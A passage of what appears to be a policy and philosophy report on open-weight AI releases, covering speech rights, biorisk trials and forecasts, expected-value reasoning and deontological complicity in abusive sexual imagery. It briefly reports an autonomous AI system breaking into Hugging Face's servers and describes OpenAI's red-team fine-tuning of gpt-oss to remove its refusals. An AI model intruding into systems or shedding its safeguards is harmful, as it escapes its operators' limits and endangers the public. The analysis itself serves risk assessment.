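Weights fit these precedents badly. No one can read a trillion numbers as a programmer reads source code, and one contributor to Lawfare, a legal publication, concludes that weights are purely instructions to a machine. Another argues that laws on language models regulate pure speech and should face the strictest review. In April, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) were still asking in *Securing the Weights* which view is right. Under the Third Circuit's test, the answer could differ from one release to another. A laboratory that publishes weights alongside a paper, so that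 others can check its findings, has a better claim to protection than a company that publishes the same file as a product. The paper itself is plainly speech. Even if the First Amendment covers weights, *Corley* suggests that a narrow law aimed at what a model can do might survive.

Listeners as well as speakers have an interest in free speech. TechFreedom, an American policy group, argues that the public has a constitutional right to receive what AI systems produce. That right would also cover the output of closed models, so for listeners, open release adds only the material that a hosted service would refuse to provide.

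Sexual material is an obvious example. Adults may want to write erotic fiction, illustrate it with invented characters, or make images with a consenting partner. American law generally protects sexual expression among adults unless it is obscene. A hosted service may refuse all such requests, or keep records that could endanger someone whose family or employer would punish them for their sexuality. The value at stake is control over one's own sexual life. An abuser takes that control from a woman when he makes a sexual image of her without consent, so he cannot appeal to it in his defence.

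In principle, a safeguard could block images of real people and allow the rest. Of the 411 openly sexual Stable Diffusion variants in the hand-labelled sample described earlier, 284 depicted no identifiable person, though some uploaders probably hid what their models were for. Such a safeguard is technically difficult because anyone who can download a model that makes explicit pictures of invented people can retrain it on photographs of a classmate. Removing sexual content from the training data offers more protection, but it also restricts adults who have done nothing wrong.

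### Using a model without asking

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the logs to leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. According to Fortune (2026), these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company for this analysis.

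Hugging Face's business is sharing open models, so it had reason to like this story, but it concluded only that defenders should have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, and said that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Fortune cites OpenAI's account that OpenAI's own models, one of them unreleased, drove the intrusion, so the attack did not need open weights. Open weights helped the defenders in this case but could help an attacker in another, because a model that cannot refuse requests from a security team also cannot refuse them from a criminal. A hosted provider could also have offered approved security teams a less restricted service if they had arranged it before the break-in.

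Besides refusing requests, a provider can disrupt people's work by raising its prices, retiring a model or closing an account, and a government can order it to do so. DSHR (2026), a technology blog, argues that companies running open models in-house give neither President Trump nor the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic a "kill-switch" over their business. These companies also keep their data to themselves, while customers of a hosted service have to trust the provider to honor any privacy terms in their contract.

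Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compares people who use open models to owners, and people who subscribe to a provider's model to renters. A tenant with a kind landlord may live undisturbed for years but still has to stay on good terms with him. Political philosophers in the republican tradition call this domination, and hold that being subject to someone else's unchecked power makes a person less free even if that power is never used. If they are right, open weights benefit even users whom no provider would ever have refused, and a record of actual refusals would not show this benefit.

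The same applies to whole societies. Tse and colleagues argue that open release makes AI less concentrated in a few rich companies and countries, and lets communities adapt models to languages that commercial developers neglect. It is less certain how far power spreads. Few people can afford to run the largest models, so many users of open models still rent them from a hosting company, though they can switch to another. They also depend on whoever trains the next version. According to DSHR, Chinese models account for 41% of generative-model downloads on Hugging Face, five percentage points more than American ones. Users who leave one small group of developers may come to rely on another, but the new group cannot take back the models it has already released. Open release also gives power to some people who use it to humiliate others.

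### Results, rights and narrower access

People value the savings and most of the research for their results. If half of an estimated gain proves false, the other half still counts, and a large enough gain of one kind can make up for a loss of another. Free speech and autonomy also have useful results, such as better criticism of powerful companies, but their defenders usually claim them as rights. The strength of such a claim does not depend on how much good comes of respecting it. The claim can also fail completely. If model weights are not speech, the developer's free-speech claim adds nothing to the case for release, however many people want to download them.

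The First Amendment restrains governments, so it would help a developer resist a ban on publishing weights, but it gives users no claim against a developer that keeps them private. Autonomy probably gives users no such claim either, since Thinking Machines would have wronged nobody by never training Inkling. Users' independence is a benefit that a company can choose to give by releasing a model, but when a legislature considers a ban, that independence is closer to a freedom people already have.

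Less open arrangements would keep only some of these benefits. In the table, hosted access means paying to use a closed model on its owner's servers, and vetted access means the developer lets approved people work with the weights.

| Benefit | Valued mainly as | Kept under hosted access? | Kept under vetted access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | A result | Partly, if providers compete | Hardly |
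| Research inside models | A result | Only a little | Mostly, for those approved |
| Publishing weights as expression | A right | No | Mostly no |
| Consensual sexual expression | A right | Partly, with less privacy | No |
| Private use | A right | Only as far as users trust the provider | Depends on the developer's terms |
| Freedom from refusal and withdrawal | A right | No | Partly, while approval lasts |
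| Dispersal of power | Both | No | Hardly |

A developer that mainly wants to advance safety research has a weaker reason to publish its weights than one that wants people to be able to use AI without its permission.

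## Small chances of mass death

No known attack aided by an AI model has killed thousands of people, so anyone judging an open model must rely on estimates. Most of the research concerns deliberately started epidemics, because few other attacks could kill so many.

Such an attack depends on a chain of steps. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) multiplies the number of people with relevant training by the share who could make a dangerous virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the share of attempts that would start an epidemic. A model that doubles one of these shares doubles the result if the others stay the same. It might do this by teaching beginners or helping people who already have the skill. But if nearly everyone fails at some other step, the model makes little difference. For this reason, *The Reality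 of AI and Biorisk* (2024) urges analysts to study the whole chain, including access to materials and laboratories. Models can also lower the risk, for example by helping scientists develop vaccines.

Open weights matter mainly because users can remove a model's safeguards. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. Some people get past such safeguards on closed models too, so the marginal risk of an open model comes only from help that an attacker could not extract from a closed model with safeguards.

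### Beginners in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help people with almost no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) switched off. Both groups had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instruction beyond safety training.

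Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

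Other results point to a modest benefit. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is weaker evidence about late 2026. It tested beginners, not trained biologists, who might use a model better because they can spot its mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since models and people's skill at using them are both improving. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) still described physical laboratory work as a significant constraint.

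Scores on written tests have risen much faster. In April 2026 SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert who had taken its virology troubleshooting test. But Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that it is hard to know what high scores mean for real attacks. The trial supports this doubt, because nearly all of its participants failed even though they could use o3, an OpenAI model that had already matched a group of top virologists on the same kind of test.

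### OpenAI's worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing, but not enough to train such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests, which cut refusals almost to zero without reducing the model's general ability. They then trained it further on biology and web browsing.

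The resulting model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It generally matched or slightly beat the best open models of the time, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that releasing it might still add a small amount of biological capability.

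OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so the comparison with them probably overstates what gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 could instead understate the risk. OpenAI chose o3 as a reference partly because it had judged that model to be below its "High" risk level, but it was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. Passing the o3 comparison therefore showed only that gpt-oss was no closer to the danger level than a model OpenAI considered acceptable, and gpt-oss could still have been close to it.

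The scores are almost no help in judging open models released more than a year later. The method is more useful, since any developer can attack its own model before publishing it. But Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites machine-learning professor David Krueger's warning that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. An attack may fail only because the testers missed a better method.

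### How far open models trail

If open models were years behind closed ones, society would have time to prepare for each new ability before anyone could download it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and the research group Epoch AI have measured the gap in general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, have measured it in hacking.

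| Ability | Source | Open models | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, on 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | 93 days |
| General, on 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 177 days |
| General, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Most capable at each time | 4 months |
| Hacking | Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Hacking | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

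AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seem to be catching up at hacking. None of these figures covers biology, where some developers remove dangerous material from the training data. But no closed model available to the public before 9 June 2026 had matched Ergo's general score. The best open models now probably answer biology questions at least as well as GPT-5.5 did in April, unless filtering has made them worse at it.

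The short gap also limits how much risk one developer can prevent by withholding a model. If another company will publish an equally capable model in four months, withholding the first one prevents about four months of added risk. A law that applied to every developer could prevent much more.

### What forecasters expect

None of these tests gives the probability of an epidemic, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. They asked how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if they assumed that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists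 on a troubleshooting test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most participants did not expect AI to match that team until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 already could.

A later survey suggests that the current risk is below 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters in connection with the laboratory trial, after o3 had reached that level, and the median answer was again 0.3%. The panels were different, and the later question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Still, forecasters may have reacted more strongly to a high test score when it was hypothetical than after it had happened.

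Parry and colleagues then told the forecasters the results of the trial. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the group with models to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Among the 65 who answered again, the median estimate of the risk of an epidemic fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters gave a median of 0.7% when asked to imagine that a repeat of the trial with newer models found a fivefold improvement. These answers suggest they thought that laboratory skill matters, but that other steps needed for an attack would still stop most attackers.

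These forecasts cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and neither survey isolates the risk from open models. Williams and colleagues came closest when they asked about a future in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% a year, falling to 0.4% if the most capable models had to stay closed and resist attempts to evade their safeguards, and if companies that make genetic material had to screen their customers and orders. Some of that drop would come from the screening, which governments could require without restricting open models.

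Open models in general could plausibly add around 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, or one in a thousand. That is about an eighth of the fall that the experts predicted. This figure is an assumption for the sake of argument, and any single release would usually add much less.

### Expected value and fanaticism

The standard way to compare risky options is by expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Righetti's central estimate is that an epidemic of this kind would kill 2.5 million people. In expected value terms, a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of such an epidemic is equivalent to 2,500 certain deaths a year. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has estimated expected deaths for open-weight models.

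The method can give strange results when probabilities are tiny and stakes are enormous. Suppose someone argues that releasing a model has one chance in a hundred billion billion of ending humanity, and so of preventing an astronomical number of future lives. If that number is large enough, the expected loss outweighs all the model's other benefits and harms, including research results, money saved and the humiliation of women by faked images. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that a large enough outcome, however improbable, can always outweigh a certain but more modest one.

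Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that rejecting fanaticism has consequences that are hard to accept. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and keeps offering trades on the same terms. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in a billion trillion of living past that night.

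There are three possible responses. One is to accept the final ticket, which is fanaticism. Another is to refuse one of the trades, which means turning down a vastly better prize to avoid a very slight increase in risk. The third is to say that each ticket is better than the one before, but the final ticket is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

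Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that fanaticism is the least bad choice. One way to avoid it is to hold that extra value counts for less as the world's total value approaches a ceiling. But then how much risk to accept now depends on how much value the world already contains, including the lives of people who died long ago. In principle, someone deciding whether to release a model might first have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were. That is absurd, though it may be no more absurd than basing the whole decision on one chance in a hundred billion billion.

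Others propose ignoring probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), set his threshold at about one in two quadrillion. These numbers are so far apart that any choice seems somewhat arbitrary. Many releases could also fall below the threshold individually while their combined risk exceeded it, so the threshold is more defensible if it applies to the total risk from a policy on open models.

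### Whether one in a thousand is tiny

The paradox concerns probabilities far smaller than those in the surveys. One in a thousand a year is ten times Buffon's threshold, and over a decade it comes to about 1%. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its chance exceeded one in 5,000 a year. The agency meant this limit for a single industrial operation, so it does not transfer directly to a technology used worldwide. But it shows that taking such odds seriously is ordinary safety policy. A person can worry about a one-in-a-thousand chance of 2.5 million deaths without accepting fanaticism. However, the risk to each person alive is less than one in a million, and some moral views give less weight to risks spread so widely.

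An expected-value calculation can also favour release. If one release adds a one-in-ten-million annual chance of an epidemic that kills millions, the expected loss is a quarter of a death a year, and modest benefits could outweigh it. Fanaticism becomes a serious problem when the possible harm is human extinction rather than an epidemic on that scale. The surveys covered only events with at least 100,000 deaths or comparable damage, so they give little guidance on the probability of extinction. A judge who counts the remote chance that release causes extinction must also count the speculative benefits, such as an open model helping someone stop a pandemic that would otherwise have ended humanity.

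### Unknown probabilities

Nobody knows the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic, whereas a roulette wheel with a thousand slots has a small but known chance of stopping at any one of them. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of forecasters gave answers from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Suppose a judge thinks the true figure is equally likely to be at either end of that range. The average is about 0.5%, or one in 200, while the geometric mean is 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. Calculating expected value requires the average, so the result depends mainly on how seriously the judge takes the most worried forecasters. A judge who thinks those forecasters are badly mistaken will get a much lower figure.

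The judge can revise an estimate of an unknown probability as evidence arrives. One AI-assisted epidemic would make the judge almost certain that the higher figure was right. Three years without one would lower the judge's confidence in that figure only from 50% to 49%, because three years without such an epidemic are likely under either figure. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may act too early on poor information or wait too long for better. Here, waiting provides very little information. Repeating the laboratory trial with late-2026 models and more experienced participants would provide much more, because it would directly measure one step in the chain.

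### Why the average is unstable

The number of deaths is as uncertain as the probability. Deaths in epidemics have a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that rare extreme cases can be large enough to dominate the total. Heights, by contrast, have a thin-tailed distribution. Nobody is ten times taller than average, so measuring a few hundred people gives a reliable mean.

In a simplified example, every epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, and an epidemic is a tenth as likely to reach any given death toll as to reach a tenth of that toll. One in a hundred would kill more than ten million. A historian with records of 50 such epidemics would have a 60% chance of finding none that large. But epidemics of that size would account for over 60% of the true average death toll, even with deaths capped at the world's population. The historian's average would probably be much too low, and a single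 new disaster could multiply it several times.

The same problem affects Righetti's estimate. He considered a future AI system, with open or closed weights, that could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack. He estimated that it would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group from 0.15% to 1%. His median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but the 90% range around the second figure ran from 1,200 to 305,000. If his uncertainty is roughly lognormal, as is common for quantities that come from multiplying many uncertain factors, the mean is about 58,000, four times the median. A judge who uses expected value needs the mean, but more data on ordinary outbreaks would do little to improve it, because most of the expected deaths come from epidemics so large that few have occurred.

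## Rights as limits on what may be traded

An expected-value calculation lets a large enough benefit outweigh any harm, whoever suffers it. Many people think some harms cannot be outweighed this way. They would say that a company may not give its customers cheaper software if that leads to sexual images of women who never agreed to them, however many customers benefit.

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, gave this idea its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that rights are side constraints, or limits on how people may be treated, and that producing more good is not enough to justify violating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives the example of someone who can stop a murderer from killing three people only by killing a fourth, innocent person. On Nozick's view, the would-be rescuer may not kill the fourth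 person, even though more people will then be wrongly killed.

Giving rights a heavy weight leads to the opposite answer. However bad one killing is, three are worse, so the man should kill the fourth person to prevent them. Trumping gives the same result, since someone who ranked freedom from non-consensual intimate imagery above any sum of money might still make one such image to prevent three others. A side constraint rules this out because it limits what each person may do, rather than giving everyone outcomes to bring about. If releasing a model violated women's rights, the developer could not defend the release by showing that the model would help police stop even more abuse.

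Nozick based his view on the separateness of persons. A patient may sensibly accept pain at the dentist's to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. But society is not a person who can set one member's loss against another's gain. Sacrificing someone for others, Nozick wrote, "uses him and benefits the others". The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry replies that a utilitarian can hold that a smaller total loss is better, whoever bears it, without imagining society as a person. The entry also finds that Nozick never fully explained how the separateness of lives gives each person a claim against everyone else. Many people accept constraints anyway because of particular cases. For example, almost everyone condemns a surgeon who kills a healthy patient to give his organs to five others.

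Nozick's constraints allow for consent, so a boxer can waive his right not to be punched. Nozick also let people cross some boundaries without consent if they paid full compensation. If that applied here, a developer could release an image generator that can make sexual images of real people and set up a fund for the victims. But many victims never learn of the images, and no sum clearly compensates a person for losing control over who sees them in a sexual situation. Nozick held that nobody may cross a boundary without consent when full compensation is impossible.

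### From the abuser's act to the developer's

A simple argument against open image generators goes like this. Making a sexual image of a real woman without her consent violates her rights. Releasing an open image generator will lead to more such images. Nobody may violate rights for the sake of other benefits, so nobody may release the generator.

The conclusion does not follow, because the developer does not make the images. The argument needs another premise, that nobody may do anything that will lead other people to violate rights. That premise would also forbid selling cameras or running a telephone network. A defender of the argument has to explain which contributions to a wrong are themselves wrong.

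Several people's choices usually come between a developer and an abusive image. Kamachee and colleagues describe what happened after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The first abusers mostly made images of celebrities. A month later, a technique called DreamBooth let users teach the model a particular person's appearance from three to five photographs. Other people trained versions of the model on pornography, built simple interfaces and ran "undressing" apps. A developer releasing a similar model now could not say that it did not expect all this, though one perhaps could have in August 2022.

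Deontologists, who think that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, disagree about how much these intervening choices matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, some apply absolute prohibitions only to people who cause an evil, and not to those who enable someone else to cause it. On this view, a man whose family will otherwise die may drive terrorists to where they will kill a policeman, although he may not kill the policeman himself. Other deontologists care most about intention. Under the doctrine of double effect, one may never intend an evil, even as a means to something good, but may sometimes accept a foreseen evil as a side effect.

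Releasing a general-purpose image generator doesn't violate the absolute prohibition on either view, since the developer neither makes the images nor wants anyone to make them. The release may still be impermissible, because saving customers money is a much weaker excuse for helping someone do wrong than the driver's need to protect his family's lives.

Critics find these distinctions morally insignificant or too easy to exploit. The legal scholar Leo Katz calls exploiting them "avoision". A company that expected undressing apps to bring it users could say that its real aim was artistic freedom, and in a narrow sense this might be true. But it is hard to do without any such distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Samuel Scheffler argues that people cannot treat one another as responsible agents unless they distinguish in some way between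 doing and allowing. This helps explain why the abuser is the main wrongdoer, but it does not show that his supplier did nothing wrong.

*Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard, 2019) discusses Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland's view that enabling harm is a way of contributing to it. On this view, a rich country that sells weapons to a dictator contributes to the terror he inflicts with them. Barry and Øverland consider knowingly giving people the means to do harm an especially troubling kind of enabling. Open release resembles an arms sale in this respect, but most people who download an image generator have no wish to hurt anyone, and the developer doesn't know which ones do.

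Another group of deontologists would ask whether the developer uses anyone. In their view, the surgeon acts wrongly because his plan depends on the healthy patient's body. But they would allow someone to divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, because diverting it would save the five even if the other worker were not there. The benefits of an open image generator do not depend on anybody's abuse, so in general its developer does not use the victims.

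A developer that trains on photographs of child abuse makes its product partly out of those children's abuse, so the constraint applies to the developer directly, whether the model is open or closed. The data behind the first Stable Diffusion models contained such photographs, as researchers reported in December 2023. Developers who have used uncurated web data since then cannot plead ignorance of the danger.

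The table orders some cases by how closely a company is involved in sexual abuse through images.

| What the company does | Its part in the wrong | What its duty plausibly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly trains a model on photographs of child abuse | Uses the victims itself | Never to do it |
| Publishes an add-on made to show a particular woman naked without her consent | Knowingly assists the abuser | Never to do it |
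| Publishes a general image generator trained on pornography, without lasting safeguards | Foreseeably contributes to harm it could have reduced | To add safeguards or hold the model back |
| Publishes an image generator after filtering the data and testing the model | Contributes less, after taking care | Depends on how much harm remains |
| Publishes a model that produces only text | Contributes very little | Nothing further on this account |

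Complicity is strongest in the second row because the add-on has hardly any other use. Kamachee and colleagues' main charge concerns the third row, where they conclude that developers who release capable video generators without properly curating the data or adding safeguards "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm". Both "foreseeably" and "mitigatable" matter, because the developer was not careless if nobody could have foreseen the harm, and if nothing could have reduced it, the only remaining complaint is that the developer released the model at all.

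A strict follower of Nozick might still hold only the abuser responsible. In Nozick's theory, people have a natural right not to be attacked, but no natural right to have strangers protect them. A developer therefore has no duty to patrol the internet for abusers. But publishing a model is the developer's own act, so a duty to take care in publishing it is not a duty to rescue.

### If someone else will release a similar model

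Governments that sell weapons to oppressive regimes often say that the regimes would get them elsewhere. Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, calls this the inconsequence argument. Developers of open models can similarly argue that holding back an image generator protects few people if a rival will soon publish an equally capable one.

The argument that someone else would do the same harm anyway is a good reply to an objection based on results, because it lowers the marginal harm. It is a much weaker reply to an objection based on a constraint on one's own conduct. A man who makes a sexual image of a colleague wrongs her even if he knows that his flatmate would otherwise make an identical one. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in which George, an unemployed chemist, is offered work on chemical and biological weapons, and a more enthusiastic chemist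 will take the job if he refuses. Williams thought it mattered that George himself would be doing the work, and that a theory based only on outcomes would miss this.

George's case is harder than the man's because it involves contributing to other people's wrongs. A duty not to contribute to harm exists largely to prevent harm, so it seems weaker when the contribution makes no difference, but it doesn't seem to disappear. A woman whose abuser used one company's model can reasonably ask that company why it didn't filter the training data, and "another company would not have filtered it either" is a poor answer.

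Replacement also works differently for jobs and for models. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) discusses replacement in career choice. Only one chemist can fill George's post, so if he accepts it he keeps out someone worse. A developer that publishes an image generator does not stop others from publishing one, and abusers can choose between them. A careful developer might draw users away from a reckless one, but many users who disliked the filtered version of Stable Diffusion seem to have stayed with the earlier version.

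Developers can also make the prediction come true by acting on it. If each of five companies releases a model because it expects the other four to do so, all five will be right, and together they will have produced an outcome that none could have prevented alone. The honest course for a company in this position is to ask what it would do if the others were waiting to see its decision.

Kamachee and colleagues discuss a version of this reasoning that they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument: models such as Alibaba's Wan are already in circulation, so the next developer has no reason to bother with safeguards. They answer that an obstacle can reduce harm even if determined people get round it, and they compare the problem with online piracy. One study they cite found that legal sales rose by 11% to 14% when search engines removed links to pirated material, although anyone willing to look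 could still find pirated copies.

The comparison is encouraging but loose. Someone who gives up looking for a pirated film can buy the same film legally, whereas someone who wants a sexual image of a classmate has no legal substitute. We also can't tell from a rise in legal sales how much piracy fell. Still, both cases involve many casual offenders who will not work hard to get what they want.

They also argue that early choices have lasting effects. Developers used LAION-5B, the collection of web images behind the first Stable Diffusion models, for more than two years before its creators published a cleaned version in August 2024, and people still use models trained on the original. Communities also form around widely used models without safeguards, and their members share ways of misusing them. A developer whose model is likely to become the standard one therefore has reason to be careful.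 But the next developer's care will not undo much of the harm, because the older models remain available.

### When a violation is only possible

If millions of people download an image generator, some will almost certainly abuse it. The chance that a model helps someone cause an epidemic is small, and constraints are much harder to apply to small chances.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes three ways to treat an act that might violate an absolute prohibition. The first is to forbid the act if there is any chance of a violation, but this would forbid almost everything, since even driving a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian. The second is to forbid it only if a violation is certain, but hardly anything is certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply. The third is to choose a threshold, such as 10%, and forbid only acts with a greater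 risk of violation.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) tested thresholds with a story about two skiers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier. He may shoot a skier who means to kill, but not one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose each skier independently has a 6% chance of being innocent, and the marksman may shoot only if the chance of innocence is below 10%. He may then shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 11.6%, so it seems he may not shoot both. If the threshold instead applies to each shot separately, he may shoot them with two bullets but not with a single bullet that passes through both.

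Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that the threshold should apply to each person who might be wronged. Neither skier faces more than a 6% risk of dying innocent, so the marksman may shoot both. Suppose an open image generator will lead to sexual images of 4,000 more people, with the risk spread evenly among 100 million women and girls. Someone will almost certainly be harmed, but each individual's risk is one in 25,000. With a threshold of one in 1,000 for each person, the developer may release the model. Publishing an add-on for making sexual images of one named woman would expose her to a risk far above that threshold.

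Huemer objects that this approach can favour spreading risk over many people even when that guarantees a victim. The same threshold would allow a policy that exposes a million people to a risk of one in 1,100 each, which would be expected to harm about 900 of them, but forbid one that exposes a single person to a risk of one in 900. Most open releases spread their risk in this way. The problem of adding up also returns when the same person faces repeated risks. After thirty releases like the one above, each woman's risk would be about one in 830, which exceeds the threshold. If thirty different companies made the releases, none of them would have crossed it. A rule that limits only each developer's own conduct would not limit this total, so someone else would have to monitor it.

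Any threshold also looks arbitrary, since there is no obvious reason to choose 10% over 9% or 12%. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive one. He imagines having a ticket to a big game and a vague memory of promising to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house that afternoon. For someone who believes that promises bind absolutely, keeping a real promise is the best outcome and breaking one is the worst. If there was no promise, going to the game is better than painting. If the chance that he promised is at least 50%, then whatever standard he sets for a good outcome, painting is at least as likely as the game to meet it, and for some standards it is more likely. Tarsney concludes that he ought to paint. Below 50%, the game is more likely to give him an outcome at least as good as going to the game with no promise broken, so the argument no longer determines what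 he ought to do.

The derivation's 50% limit is far too high for a risk of mass death. The result also depends on ranking a kept promise above everything else. If keeping the promise only avoided a wrong, and ranked below a free afternoon at the game, then under the same argument he would have to paint only if he was certain that he had promised. Refusing to publish a dangerous model seems more like avoiding a wrong than achieving the best possible outcome.

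A different approach keeps expected value but caps the value of ordinary benefits. Suppose saving lives is worth at most 100 points, however many people are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as minus 1,000. Then no number of lives saved can justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough lives can justify up to a 10% risk of killing one. If a graver violation counts as minus one million, the largest acceptable risk falls to one in 10,000. This approach handles small risks sensibly, but it turns the constraint back into a weight, and somebody must still choose the numbers.

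Some philosophers think that the rules for individuals are a poor guide to what governments may permit. Any government that permits a new technology, or runs criminal courts, knows that some innocent people will suffer as a result. Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Open models come closer to meeting this condition for some risks than for others. An epidemic would threaten nearly everyone, including the people who gain from open models, but women and girls bear almost all the risk of sexual images, while men share the savings. To meet Hansson's condition, a society that allows open image generators would need to do much more for victims, for example by getting images removed quickly.

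### Rights and catastrophe

Absolute constraints are hardest to defend when obeying them leads to disaster. In a standard example, a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless an official tortures one innocent person. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". But Nozick, in a footnote, left open whether rights might yield to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror".

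Threshold deontologists hold that moral constraints apply up to a point, but when keeping them would have terrible enough consequences, the consequences determine what is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology distinguishes a fixed threshold from a sliding one, which is higher for graver wrongs. With a sliding threshold, it would take a much greater emergency to justify torturing a child than breaking a promise.

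Larry Alexander has argued that any such threshold is arbitrary. If torture is permissible to save a thousand lives, it is unclear why it would not be permissible to save nine hundred. A threshold can also have bizarre results. If 999 people were in danger, one short of the threshold, a rescuer could pull one more person into danger and then save all thousand by torturing an innocent person. A sliding threshold may avoid some of these problems, but it can be hard to distinguish from a theory that simply gives extra weight to a person's own wrongdoing.

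A threshold deontologist can reply that many sensible distinctions lack a precise boundary. Nobody can say exactly how many grains make a heap, but a million do and three don't. This seems a fair answer to the complaint that no exact number is correct. It doesn't help much with cases near the boundary, and a law on open models might have to pick a number anyway.

Most effects of an ordinary release fall far below such a threshold. Cheaper software does not avert a catastrophe, so it could not override a constraint that protected women from abuse. But if an open model were the only way to develop a vaccine in time to stop a deadly epidemic, a threshold deontologist could accept some abuse of the same model.

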